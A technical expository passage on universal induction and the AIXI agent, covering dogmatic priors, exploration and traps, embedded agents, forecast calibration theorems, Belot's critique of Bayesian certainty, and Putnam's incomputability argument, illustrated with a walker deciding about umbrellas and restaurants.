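The dogmatic prior is more troubling. Choose any computable policy π, however foolish, and any small number ε. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, the reward is 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. They then form a new mixture:

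ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

Because it contains ξ, the new mixture still gives positive weight to every environment in the class, and so it is universal. (The weights may add up to less than 1.)

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes, so their relative weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, the agent still gives ν, the environment with hell in it, a weight of 99% after following π for a million steps.

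If the agent considers departing from π, ν contributes nothing to the expected value, and ξ contributes at most its own weight, ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If the agent keeps to π, the two environments agree and its expected value is simply the value of π under ξ. So whenever

value of π under ξ, given the history so far > ε

following π is the only optimal action. The agent abandons π only when it expects so little from π that it has almost nothing to lose.

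For the walker, π could be "always eat in the canteen". The canteen is worth 0.6, so ε can be as large as 0.5. The mixture then gives hell a weight of two thirds, so a visit to the bistro is worth at most one third and she never goes. Giving her more evenings helped before, but it doesn't here, because under ν a single visit ruins all the remaining evenings.

Leike and Hutter also apply the result to sequence prediction, with a reward of 1 for each correct bit. A policy that gets every third bit right has an average reward of 1/3, so an AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior follows it and does worse than random guessing. An agent that cares only about the next reward predicts well, however, because a threat about the future has no effect on it. The loss theorems for pure prediction still hold because they concern a user who minimises only the current loss.

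Leike and Hutter prove that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI, because requiring a prior to be universal puts almost no restriction on what the agent does. They regard both machines as unnatural, however, and their proofs do not show that an ordinary programming language would make an agent dogmatic.

### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's intelligence by its average performance over all computable environments:

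Υ(π) = Σ w_ν · (value of π in ν)

AIXI gets the highest possible score on an intelligence measure that uses the same universal prior as the agent, but the ranking can reverse if the priors differ. For example, an environment can give a reward of 0 forever if the agent starts with the action that a particular AIXI would choose, and 1 forever if it starts with any other action. If the measure gives this environment a weight of 0.99 and shares the remaining 0.01 among all the others, that AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter similarly find a universal prior under which doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy.

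Pareto optimality is a weak requirement in pure prediction, and in decision-making it excludes no policy. For any policy π and any proposed improvement on it, there is a computable environment that leads the agent to the first point where the two policies differ, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes the other. No other policy therefore does at least as well as π in every environment, so every policy is Pareto-optimal.

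AIXI still maximises expected reward under its own prior and learns to predict the results of its own actions. It also does well in some narrower classes of environments. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, recall Hutter's result that if any policy can learn from a history produced by another policy to act optimally in every environment of a class, then AIXI can too. The walker could thus learn about the bistro from a friend's diary. But no policy can do this in the class of all computable environments. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a choice of machine.

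Universal induction is therefore in much the same position as ordinary Bayesianism, where the prior also influences what a person does. The difference is that supporters of universal induction had hoped to remove the freedom to choose a prior, but they have not done so for an active agent.

### Looking for a natural machine

One response is to exclude strange machines. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify them from how universal machines simulate one another. He assigned a probability to one machine simulating another, based on the length of the interpreter, and looked for a distribution over machines that this process would leave unchanged. Leike and Hutter call the attempt "remarkable but unsuccessful" because no such distribution exists.

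A simpler proposal is to accept a machine only if short interpreters connect it, in both directions, with some standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that someone still has to choose the standard machine. Their figures also suggest that the test is too lenient. It excludes the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, since simulating the standard machine on the indifferent one takes m extra bits. For the dogmatic prior, the same simulation takes only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or 7 bits when ε is 0.01. In the other direction, the interpreter has to contain descriptions of the standard machine, of ε and of the policy π. The test therefore excludes complicated dogmas, which need a long interpreter, but still admits simple ones such as "do nothing".

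Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. For the walker, this amounts to reading other people's restaurant reviews before she chooses. Such training should weaken a dogma if the data include cases where somebody departed from π and nothing terrible happened, but not if every agent in the data followed π.

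### Forcing the agent to explore

The other solution is to change how the agent acts. A single visit to the bistro would answer the walker's question and refute the dogma, since ν assigns probability zero to any reward after a departure from π. An agent that sometimes departs from its plan can therefore recover from a bad prior, provided it survives the departures.

Theorists judge such agents by asymptotic optimality, which looks at the gap between the agent's value and the best possible value from the same point onwards. The strong version requires this gap to go to zero. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy achieves this in all computable environments, and Kim and Lee note that the gap cannot even stay below any fixed ε less than 1/4. The weak version requires only that the average gap over all steps so far go to zero. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that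 AIXI fails this version too. Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which adds periods of exploration to Bayesian planning, satisfies it for any choice of reference machine.

In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one environment at random according to its posterior weights, acts for a while as if that environment were true, and then draws again. If the walker drew a new environment each evening, she would act on the good-cook hypothesis with probability 1/129 and have about a 54% chance of trying the bistro within 100 evenings. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the value of Thompson sampling converges to the optimal value.

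Kim and Lee obtain a similar result with a simpler kind of exploration. Their agent, AIQI, applies universal induction directly to the total reward that will follow each action, without predicting the environment in detail. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted total, but with a small probability τ it picks an action at random. They prove that, with probability 1, its gap eventually stays below any ε chosen in advance, as long as τ and the other settings are small or fine enough for that ε. The condition on τ is

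τ ≤ ε(1 − γ)/10

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.1, the agent may act at random in at most one step in 10,000.

The theorem requires the agent's hypotheses to include the true distribution of its future rewards, and that distribution depends on the agent's own policy. Any positive weight on the true distribution is enough, so the choice of language doesn't matter in the long run. The choice still affects how long it takes for the theorem's result to hold, and the theorem puts no limit on that time.

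### What exploration costs

All these definitions compare the agent with the best policy from the situation it has already reached, so they disregard any damage it did on the way there. Suppose one of two actions is fatal, meaning that every later reward is zero, and that AIQI has a τ of 1/10,000 and would never take that action deliberately. It still takes the fatal action by accident with a probability of 1/20,000 at each step. The chance that it has done so is about 63% after 20,000 steps, and in the long run it is certain. From then on no policy can earn any reward, so the gap between the agent and the best policy is zero and the agent counts as asymptotically optimal.

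Leike and Hutter raise this problem for weak asymptotic optimality. An agent can achieve this optimality by entering a trap, which they describe as part of the environment the agent can't leave, where the best policy is simple and the rewards may be very low. They add that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

If the environment always lets the agent recover from its mistakes, the objection no longer applies. The bistro is such a case, since a bad meal spoils only one evening. Under a recoverability assumption, Leike shows that the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average reward lost per step goes to zero. This regret includes the rewards lost along the way, which asymptotic optimality does not measure.

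If the walker instead has an unlabelled bottle of pills, she can't safely try them to find out whether they are poisonous. Unless someone has tested them, she must decide from her prior and any indirect evidence. She could plan for the worst hypothesis she finds plausible, but her prior also affects which hypotheses she finds plausible. The influence of the language is therefore hardest to remove when a mistake would do the most harm.

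### Agents that are part of their environment

Whichever programming language is used, AIXI is guaranteed to learn to predict the results of its own actions, provided the true environment is in the class it considers. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without believing that the game is simulating her. A real agent, however, is part of the world it is trying to predict, and so are any other agents like it. Because AIXI is not computable, an environment that contains a second AIXI is outside the class. Dominance then no longer ensures that the agent's predictions become accurate, even about what it observes.

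In game theory, a player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive weight to what the other players will actually do. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* why this condition is hard to meet. Suppose the first player's policy is missing from the second player's hypotheses. Adding it changes the second player's beliefs and therefore her best policy, which may now be missing from the first player's hypotheses. Adding that policy changes the first player's best policy, and so on. The players need a class of hypotheses that already contains the best policies of agents who reason with it.

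The most direct way to model AIXI as part of its world is to have it predict its own actions and percepts as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter study this version, called joint AIXI, in a very easy environment where each percept copies the action before it. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the joint predictor never converges to the correct prediction. Ordinary AIXI's mixture learns the rule from any sequence of actions, because it gives the copying environment a fixed weight that the actions can't reduce. In joint AIXI, each action also counts as evidence about which hypothesis is true, so some sequences of actions can keep shifting weight away from the hypotheses that predict the copying.

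This is a worst case, and Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether joint AIXI behaves well in practice, since the sequences in question are not computable and it might never produce one. As a partial remedy, they describe rescaling the predictions so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to one. The predictor then learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions, but they doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance.

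A more thorough remedy is the reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. A typical question is whether a given program will output 1 with probability greater than q. If the probability is exactly q, the device may answer at random, which prevents the contradictions that self-reference would otherwise create. An agent that uses the device is among the things it can form beliefs about, so its prior has a grain of truth. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because one such oracle is limit computable, meaning that a program can approximate it with guesses that eventually settle. Kim and Lee use reflective oracles to satisfy the condition in their theorem.

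Meulemans and colleagues use the same device, and an alternative of their own, for agents whose hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent itself. Such an agent updates on its own actions as well as its percepts, which can change its decisions even when the rewards stay the same. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. The agent will defect if it treats the two choices as unconnected, but it has a reason to cooperate if it takes its own choice as evidence about what its copy will do.

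An agent will often be uncertain whether the other player is a copy of itself. A universal prior favors short programs, so it gives more weight to a universe with two similar agents than to one with two unrelated agents, because a program can use the same code for both similar agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under a universal prior, the agent's policy therefore always carries some information about the rest of the universe. How much information it carries depends on how well the two agents' programs compress together, which depends on the reference machine. Two embedded agents with the same rewards and evidence could thus disagree about whether to cooperate with a stranger because they measure program length in different languages.

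If the prior contains a grain of truth, the agent's predictions converge to those of the true universe, but only along the history its own policy produces. So an embedded agent can also keep a false belief about an action it never takes. Meulemans and colleagues leave active exploration, such as Thompson sampling, to future work.

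## Are its probabilities calibrated, and is calibration enough for good decisions?

The convergence theorem compares a forecaster's probabilities with μ, which nobody can look up, but anyone can check calibration from the forecaster's record. For example, the walker may have said "20%" on a hundred mornings. She is calibrated if it rained on about 20 of those days and the other probabilities she uses also match how often it rained.

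To state this exactly, let Y_i be 1 if it rains on day i and 0 if it doesn't, let p_i be her forecast, and choose a set of test days. She is calibrated on that set if

(1/n) · Σ (Y_i − p_i) → 0

where the sum covers the first n test days and n grows without limit. The usual test sets group days by forecast, such as all days with a forecast between 19% and 21%. A critic may also test Mondays, or days after rain, but must decide whether to include a day before seeing its weather. Otherwise the critic could pick only the rainy days and discredit almost anyone.

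Three claims about calibration are easy to confuse: that a Bayesian expects to be calibrated, that a universal mixture becomes calibrated if μ is computable, and that somebody's past record was calibrated.

### A Bayesian's view of her own forecasts

The statistician Philip Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a Bayesian who learns each outcome before making her next forecast must give probability 1 to being calibrated on any infinite test set that a critic selects in the permitted way.

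Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the error Y_i − p_i has an expected value of zero whatever has happened so far, because p_i is her probability of rain. Her errors are therefore like winnings in a fair game. Each has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average of n errors has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is 0.01 after 2,500 test days. To reach a result about the limit, Dawid divides the nth error by n. The variances of these scaled errors add up to at most ¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41. The total winnings in a fair game converge with probability 1 if their total variance is finite, so the sum of the scaled errors converges, which implies that the average error goes to zero.

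A forecaster may expect to be calibrated and still be wrong. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, imagines someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. Her beliefs are consistent and she expects perfect calibration, but one of her forecasts will probably fail within days.

The theorem also has an awkward consequence for forecasters with bad records. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day that he thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or not. Under his own probabilities, the results should behave like tosses of a fair coin. Now suppose 80 of the first 100 days are hotter than the temperature he named. A fair coin would land heads that often less than once in a billion trials, yet he must put the result down to luck. He can't correct tomorrow's figure, because it already takes the whole record into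 account. Dawid concludes that a forecaster should treat his prior like a statistical forecasting system and replace it when it performs badly. That breaks the rules of Bayesian updating, and Dawid admits that the replacement may do no better.

The result requires feedback. According to *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982), someone who doesn't learn the outcomes as she goes expects to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if she regards them as independent. A quiz contestant who must answer a hundred questions before hearing any results can therefore doubt her own calibration without being inconsistent.

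Universal induction partly solves the problem of miscalibration. Suppose a computable forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on days when it rains 20% of the time. A corrected version that gives 20% on those days is also computable, so it has positive weight in universal induction's mixture of forecasters. Let a forecaster's loss each day be −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual weather. Sterkenburg shows that, on every sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any forecaster in the mixture by at most log₂(1/w), where w is that forecaster's weight. The mixture can therefore learn to correct any computable forecaster. This argument doesn't show that the mixture can correct its own errors, because the mixture is not computable and a corrected version of it may not be among the forecasters it includes.

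### Calibration when μ is computable

Sterkenburg derives the convergence of a mixture ξ over computable distributions from a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. If ξ gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under μ, then with μ-probability 1, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero. ξ meets this condition because it dominates μ. The result covers long-range questions, such as whether it will rain on more than 100 days next year, as well as tomorrow's weather.

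Dawid's theorem implies that the forecasts of μ are calibrated with μ-probability 1. Since μ generates the weather, this is the actual probability of calibration and not just a belief. The forecasts of ξ approach those of μ, so they are calibrated too.

We can also use the convergence theorem's limit on D to calculate how long this can take. With only two outcomes, the total expected squared error in the chance of rain is at most D/2, so the average absolute error over n test days is at most √(D/2n). If μ has a complexity of 20 bits, this is 0.26 for 100 test days, 0.083 for 1,000 and 0.026 for 10,000. The limit applies to each test set separately. If the walker says "90%" about once a month, she needs eight years to collect 100 such days, and the theorem still allows an average error of up to 26 percentage points in those forecasts.

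A good record is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If the true chance of rain is 20%, the number of rainy days in 100 has a standard deviation of 4. Over those 100 days, a forecaster who says 20% when the true chance is 25% will often look calibrated. The gap takes about 250 days to reach two standard deviations. Dawid adds that a forecaster can be calibrated just by quoting the long-run frequency of rain every day.

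Forecasts can be calibrated overall but badly miscalibrated on a subset of days. In a town where it rains on 60% of days that follow a rainy day and 10% of days that follow a dry one, it rains on 20% of days overall. A Bayesian who assumes that the days are independent, and starts with a uniform prior over the chance of rain, forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r rainy days out of n. Her forecasts settle at 20%, which is calibrated over all days but far too low for days after rain. A universal mixture would eventually be calibrated on both sets of days, because a short program can describe the dependence on yesterday's weather.

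### A sequence to defeat any forecaster

Dawid (1982) doubted that any prior could be calibrated on every sequence, but did not rule it out. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved that none can be. For any forecaster, it describes weather in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast. If the forecast x is at most 1/2, it rains with probability x + 1/2, and otherwise with probability 1 − x. The forecast therefore never equals the chance of rain. When the forecaster says 30%, it rains 80% of the time, and when she says 70%, it rains 30% of the time.

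A simpler version from the same year has no randomness. It rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so the days with low forecasts are all rainy and the days with high forecasts are all dry. At least one of these groups is infinite.

If the weather proves a computable forecaster wrong every day, the weather is computable too, so the universal mixture learns to predict it. No computable weather can prove the mixture itself wrong every day, because the mixture makes only finitely many mistakes on a computable sequence. A person who believes that the world is computable can therefore accept Oakes's theorem and still trust the mixture.

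*Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot 2013) reports Mark Schervish's finding that there are uncountably many sequences on which no computable forecaster is calibrated. Belot strengthens this with a game in which two players take turns adding any finite run of weather to a growing sequence. On her turns, the second player makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, until the average error is at least 0.25 either on the days with forecasts below 50% or on the rest. She can do this on every turn, whatever the first player does, so the forecaster is not calibrated on the finished sequence. Topologists call a set "meagre", and regard it as negligible, when the second player can always keep the finished sequence out of it. In this sense, the sequences on which a given forecaster is calibrated are negligible.

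Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who picks her forecasts partly by chance can be calibrated on every sequence, with a probability as close to 1 as she likes. This holds even if an adversary who knows her method chooses the weather, as long as the adversary fixes each day's weather before seeing which forecast she has drawn. As Belot notes, randomising doesn't help if the adversary can react to the forecast.

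In a simple version that Foster published in 1999, the walker uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. Suppose that when she said 20%, it rained on 6 more days than the forecasts implied, and when she said 30%, it rained on 3 fewer. She now says 20% with probability 1/3 and 30% with probability 2/3. If it rains, she is twice as likely to reduce the shortfall of 3 as to increase the surplus of 6, so the two effects on her total squared error almost cancel on average. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed and again almost cancel. A neighbouring pair of this kind always exists, because it can't rain less often than a 0% forecast implies or more often than a 100% forecast implies. The small remainder comes from the gap between 20% and 30%, so a finer scale reduces it.

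This method assumes nothing about the weather, but it can stay calibrated without discovering any patterns in it. In the town where rain tends to follow rain, it could keep forecasting a roughly 20% chance of rain.

### Belot's charge of arrogance

Dawid's theorem is one of a family of results that make Bayesians certain of their own success. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) uses an old word for pride to describe this certainty. Belot's examples include questions that no finite record can settle. Suppose the walker wants to know whether the rain will one day stop for good. She is open-minded if, whatever weather she has seen so far, some further weather would bring her probability that it will stop to at least one half, and other weather would bring it below one half.

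Enough dry days will lead the forecaster to think the rain has probably stopped for good, and enough irregular weather after that will lead her to think it probably hasn't. If the weather keeps alternating this way, she never settles on an answer. By the topological standard, nearly all sequences keep her switching forever, yet she gives them a total probability of zero. A mixture over all computable distributions is open to the same objection, since it gives positive weight both to every sequence that ends in permanent drought and to a fair coin. Belot concedes that non-Bayesian methods fail in the same way, but he objects that Bayesians must be certain they won't fail.

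Cisewski and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reject the topological standard, arguing that it would itself require extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. If a fair coin is tossed forever, the proportion of heads approaches one half with probability 1, but the set of sequences with this property is meagre. A rule against giving probability 1 to meagre sets would therefore forbid anyone to believe that a coin is fair. Cisewski and colleagues prefer to call a person modest if new evidence can resolve her disagreements with others, and they use the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to say when it can.

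But Belot may not need such a strong rule. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, read him as asking only that a rational person be allowed some doubt about her own convergence. They grant that standard Bayesianism forbids this doubt, and suggest weakening the theory by dropping countable additivity, which requires the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events to equal the sum of their probabilities. With only finite additivity, a person can give a positive probability to failing to converge. Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, had proposed the same solution.

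Gong and colleagues (2021) argue that the probabilities in both proposals can be deceptive, meaning that they converge to certainty in something false. It is also unclear which guarantees still hold for merely finitely additive probabilities. One useful guarantee for a decision-maker would be that, once some histories with a small total probability are excluded, every level of accuracy has a deadline by which her probabilities are that accurate on all the remaining histories. Michael Nielsen published a theorem in 2021 stating that two conditions are together necessary and sufficient for such deadlines. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, prove the theorem false. They construct probabilities that meet both conditions and converge to the truth with probability 1, but have no such deadlines.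 Other merely finitely additive probabilities do have them.

Belot's examples also depend on the question being asked. In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando (2024) identifies several classes of questions on which Bayesians succeed for topologically typical sequences, including questions whose answers depend almost continuously on the data. But she also finds that sufficiently complex classes contain questions on which Bayesians fail for typical sequences.

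Belot is right that a Bayesian's certainty is not evidence that she is reliable. Her certainty also affects her decisions, because events to which she gives probability zero add nothing to an expected utility. If someone offers to monitor the walker's forecasts for bias and correct them, she will judge the service worthless unless the monitor knows something about the weather that she doesn't. For a user of universal induction, this confidence is justified if the world is computable, but otherwise it may be unjustified without her being able to tell from her prior.

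### Random sequences that mislead a universal prior

Even with a computable μ, convergence with probability 1 allows exceptions. These might all be atypical sequences, such as a fair coin landing heads forever. Martin-Löf randomness, a standard definition from the 1960s, makes this idea precise. A sequence is random relative to μ if it passes every statistical test that a program could carry out, and the data form such a sequence with μ-probability 1. Equivalently, a sequence is random if, for some constant c, every beginning of it has at most c times as much probability under M as under μ.

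*On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) shows that convergence can fail even on random sequences. The paper takes μ to be a fair coin and builds a sequence α one bit at a time. The nth bit is 0 if adding 0 gives a string to which M assigns a probability of at most 2^(−n), and 1 otherwise. M's probability for each initial segment of α therefore never exceeds the fair coin's, so α is random.

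The next step is to construct a hypothesis ν that approximates α from below. Wherever α has a 0 followed by a 1, ν predicts the 0 with certainty. Because ν is in Solomonoff's class, the mixture (8/9)ν + (1/9)M is still universal. Yet the mixture gives each of those 0s a probability of at least 2/3, when the correct probability is 1/2. The fraction of the sequence made up of such places does not shrink to zero, so the mixture's forecasts never converge to the correct probabilities.

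This doesn't affect a decision-maker's expected losses, because the sequence α has probability zero under the fair coin. No program can print α either, since its definition uses M. Even on α, the favoured bit at those places is the one that comes up, so she isn't losing her bets there.

*Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends the failure beyond one strange prior and a fair coin to other computable distributions whose forecasts stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. Saarinen also recounts a 2015 result of Lattimore and Hutter that every universal mixture fails on some random sequence, so choosing a better reference machine would not help. Hutter and Muchnik found a predictor that converges on all random sequences for every computable μ, but it isn't universal because it doesn't dominate every hypothesis in the class.

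A more practical difficulty arises when only some of the bits follow a pattern. Suppose the mornings in a town have no computable pattern, but the weather each evening is the same as that morning's. The walker goes out only in the evening, so she needs to learn only that rule. The convergence theorem doesn't apply, because no computable distribution generates the whole sequence. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, 2011) shows that a universal predictor still learns computable rules of this kind if its probabilities are normalised to add up to one, as in the partial remedy for joint AIXI. Without normalisation, it can fail to learn even very simple rules.

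### What the umbrella requires

Suppose it rains on 20% of days and the walker's losses are those in Hutter's table, so she takes the umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is above 1/8. Her average loss depends on who supplies the forecast.

| Forecast | Calibrated? | What she does | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20% | Yes | Always takes the umbrella | 0.14 |
| Always 10% | No | Always wears sunglasses | 0.20 |
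| Always 90% | No | Always takes the umbrella | 0.14 |
| 60% after rain, 10% after a dry day | Yes, if rain follows that pattern | Takes the umbrella only after rain | 0.124 |
| 100% on rainy days, 0% on dry days | Yes | Takes the umbrella only in rain | 0.06 |
| 0% on rainy days, 100% on dry days | No | Takes the umbrella only in sunshine | 0.28 |

The calibrated forecasters give her losses from 0.06 to 0.14, depending on how well they separate rainy days from dry ones, which calibration doesn't measure. Poor calibration also doesn't always do harm. A forecaster who always says 90% is badly calibrated but leads her to the same action as one who always says 20%. The forecaster in the last row is the worst to follow, although anyone who noticed the pattern could get perfect forecasts by reversing them.

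If a forecaster is calibrated, a decision maker can't improve her decisions by reinterpreting the forecasts. On the days when the forecaster gives rain a probability of p, it rains with frequency p, so the average loss of each action equals the expected loss she calculated. The action with the lowest expected loss was therefore the best single action for that group of days. This holds whatever loss she assigns to each combination of action and weather.

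Theorists express the guarantee as a limit on swap regret. Ordinary regret compares her average loss with that of the best single action used every day. Swap regret compares it with her average loss under a rule of the form "whenever I took this action, take that one instead". Suppose she can also take a taxi, at a loss of 0.25 in any weather. A forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on 40% of days, but it rains on only half of them. On the remaining days the forecaster correctly gives a 0% chance. She takes the taxi on the 100% days and sunglasses on the others, for an average loss of 0.10. No single action used every day does better, since the umbrella would lose 0.14. But if she replaced every taxi with the umbrella, her average loss would fall to 0.08, so her swap regret is 0.02.

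### Forecasts for many users

A forecaster who knows who will use her forecasts does not need full calibration. Shengjia Zhao and colleagues introduced a weaker condition, decision calibration, in 2021. For a specified set of users, it requires the losses expected under the forecasts to match the actual losses, both when users follow their own decision rules and when they follow one another's. These users can then trust their loss estimates, and none would do better by adopting another's rule.

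For the walker alone, this means only that the average forecast on her umbrella days must match the frequency of rain on those days, and likewise for her sunglasses days. Suppose the forecaster says 15% on half the days and 25% on the other half, while the chance of rain is 20% on all of them. Neither forecast is calibrated, but the walker loses nothing, because she takes the umbrella every day and the average forecast is 20%. Her neighbour, whose loss for carrying an umbrella in sunshine is 0.2, switches to the umbrella when the forecast reaches 2/9. He therefore takes it on the 25% days and has an average loss of 0.21, whereas wearing sunglasses every day would have given him 0.20.

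A weather service doesn't know all its users, and Robert Kleinberg and colleagues proposed U-calibration for such cases in 2023. The U-calibration error is the largest total regret that any user with losses within fixed limits could have from acting on the forecasts, compared with always taking the best single action. The researchers give a randomised method that keeps this error to the order of √T over T days for every sequence of outcomes, so each such user's average regret goes to zero as T grows.

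Full calibration takes longer to achieve. In a 2025 paper, Yuval Dagan and colleagues proved that on some sequences the total calibration error of any method grows at least as fast as T^0.54389, where T is the number of days. They also found a method whose error grows slightly more slowly than T^(2/3), the rate Foster and Vohra had achieved. Over a million days, ignoring constant factors, √T is 1,000, the lower bound is about 1,830 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

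U-calibration limits only ordinary regret, so a user could still have done better by taking an umbrella every time she took a taxi. Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu closed most of this gap in 2024 with a method that keeps the swap regret of every such user to the order of √T log T. This is possible despite the slower rate for calibration because a forecasting error harms a user only if it changes what she does.

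For the same reason, forecasts that are almost calibrated can be useless. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster says 49.9% on the rainy days and 50.1% on the dry ones. Moving each forecast by a tenth of a percentage point would make them all 50%, which is calibrated. But someone who bets on rain whenever the forecast is above 50%, and on dry weather otherwise, loses every bet. Jason Hartline, Wu and Yunran Yang showed in 2025 that adding random noise to the forecasts fixes this problem. If the original forecasts are within ε of being calibrated on average, people who use the noisy versions have an average swap regret on the order of √ε.

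A universal mixture that has come close to μ does not have this problem. If its forecast is within a tenth of a point of the true probability, choosing the wrong side of a threshold loses very little expected utility, as the walker found at 1/8. In the lost-bets example, the forecasts were close to 50%, but 50% was not the true probability for someone who could have known which days would be rainy.

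The choice between universal induction and a U-calibrated method therefore depends on what the user is willing to assume. Hutter's loss bound holds for every user with bounded losses, because the forecasts don't depend on who uses them. In the town where rain follows rain, a U-calibrated forecaster may leave the walker's average loss at 0.14 forever, since that is the loss of the best single action. With universal induction, her average loss approaches 0.124 if μ is computable. If μ has 20 bits, Hutter's general bound guarantees that she is ahead in expected total loss only after about 28,600 days, or 78 years, though she could be ahead much sooner.

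## Can any of this be computed?

The guarantees so far assume that the walker can calculate the forecasts of ξ, but no program can produce them to a chosen precision, even with unlimited time and memory. She could run a program whose guesses eventually settle on the right forecast, though she would never know when they had settled. Or she could use a computable substitute, though it would fail to predict some computable patterns.

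### Putnam's argument

Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic aimed at a formula for how strongly evidence confirms a prediction. In a 1963 critique, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that such a formula should eventually pick up any pattern that a program can generate, since working scientists could, and that it should be computable, or nobody could use it. He proved that no formula meets both conditions.

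His proof takes any computable forecaster and constructs weather to defeat it. As in the simpler version of Oakes's theorem, it rains whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. The forecaster never assigns the actual weather a probability above 50%, so it assigns the first n days together a probability of at most 2^(−n). Someone who bets on the more likely weather, and on rain when the chances are equal, loses every bet. Yet the weather is computable, because generating it only requires running the forecaster's program and comparing each forecast with 50%.

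Take the earlier Bayesian who treats the days as independent and forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2):

| Day | Forecast chance of rain | Weather | Probability she gave to that weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Dry | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | Rain | 33% |
| 3 | 50% | Dry | 50% |
| 4 | 40% | Rain | 40% |
| 5 | 50% | Dry | 50% |
| 6 | 43% | Rain | 43% |

The forecaster never learns this weather pattern, even though it simply alternates. She could add the alternating hypothesis to her prior, but her improved forecasting method would still be computable, so the same construction gives a new weather sequence that it fails to predict.

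The universal mixture therefore can't be computable. If it were, the weather sequence constructed against it would be one of its hypotheses, with some fixed weight w. By dominance, the mixture would give the first n days of that sequence a probability of at least w, however large n is, but the construction keeps this probability at most 2^(−n). With w = 2^(−20), the two bounds contradict each other from day 21.

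Putnam believed that ordinary science escapes his argument. Scientists can accept the first proposed hypothesis that agrees with all the data, and if anyone proposes the true one, they will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg replies in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that this method needs hypotheses supplied from outside. No program can supply all the computable hypotheses and nothing else, and a Bayesian with access to the same supply would do just as well as Putnam's scientists. The reply is convincing unless human inventiveness is incomputable, which nobody knows how to test.

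*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a similar construction to prove that the agent AIXI is not computable on any reference machine. If it were, a program could simulate AIXI and run an environment that gives reward 0 for as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 forever after its first departure. This environment would have some positive weight w in AIXI's prior. As AIXI learned that its own behaviour brings no reward, its expected value would fall towards 0 and eventually below w. But departing would have an expected value of at least w, because everything AIXI had observed would be consistent with this environment. So AIXI would not be choosing the action with the highest expected value, which contradicts its definition.

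### Levin's way round the argument

Logicians had met the same difficulty with ordinary functions. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions that always return an answer, f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Then the function g(n) = f_n(n) + 1 would be computable and always return an answer, but it would differ from every function on the list. So no program can produce such a list. But a program can list all programs if the list includes those that run forever on some inputs. If program n never finishes on input n, there is no answer to add 1 to, so the contradiction does not arise.

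Levin's wider class of hypotheses does the same for probabilities. We can approximate M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−length) to a running total whenever one has printed x. The total never falls, and it approaches M(x), so M is lower semicomputable and belongs to the class it dominates. Putnam's recipe no longer works on the running totals, because a total now below some threshold may later rise above it.

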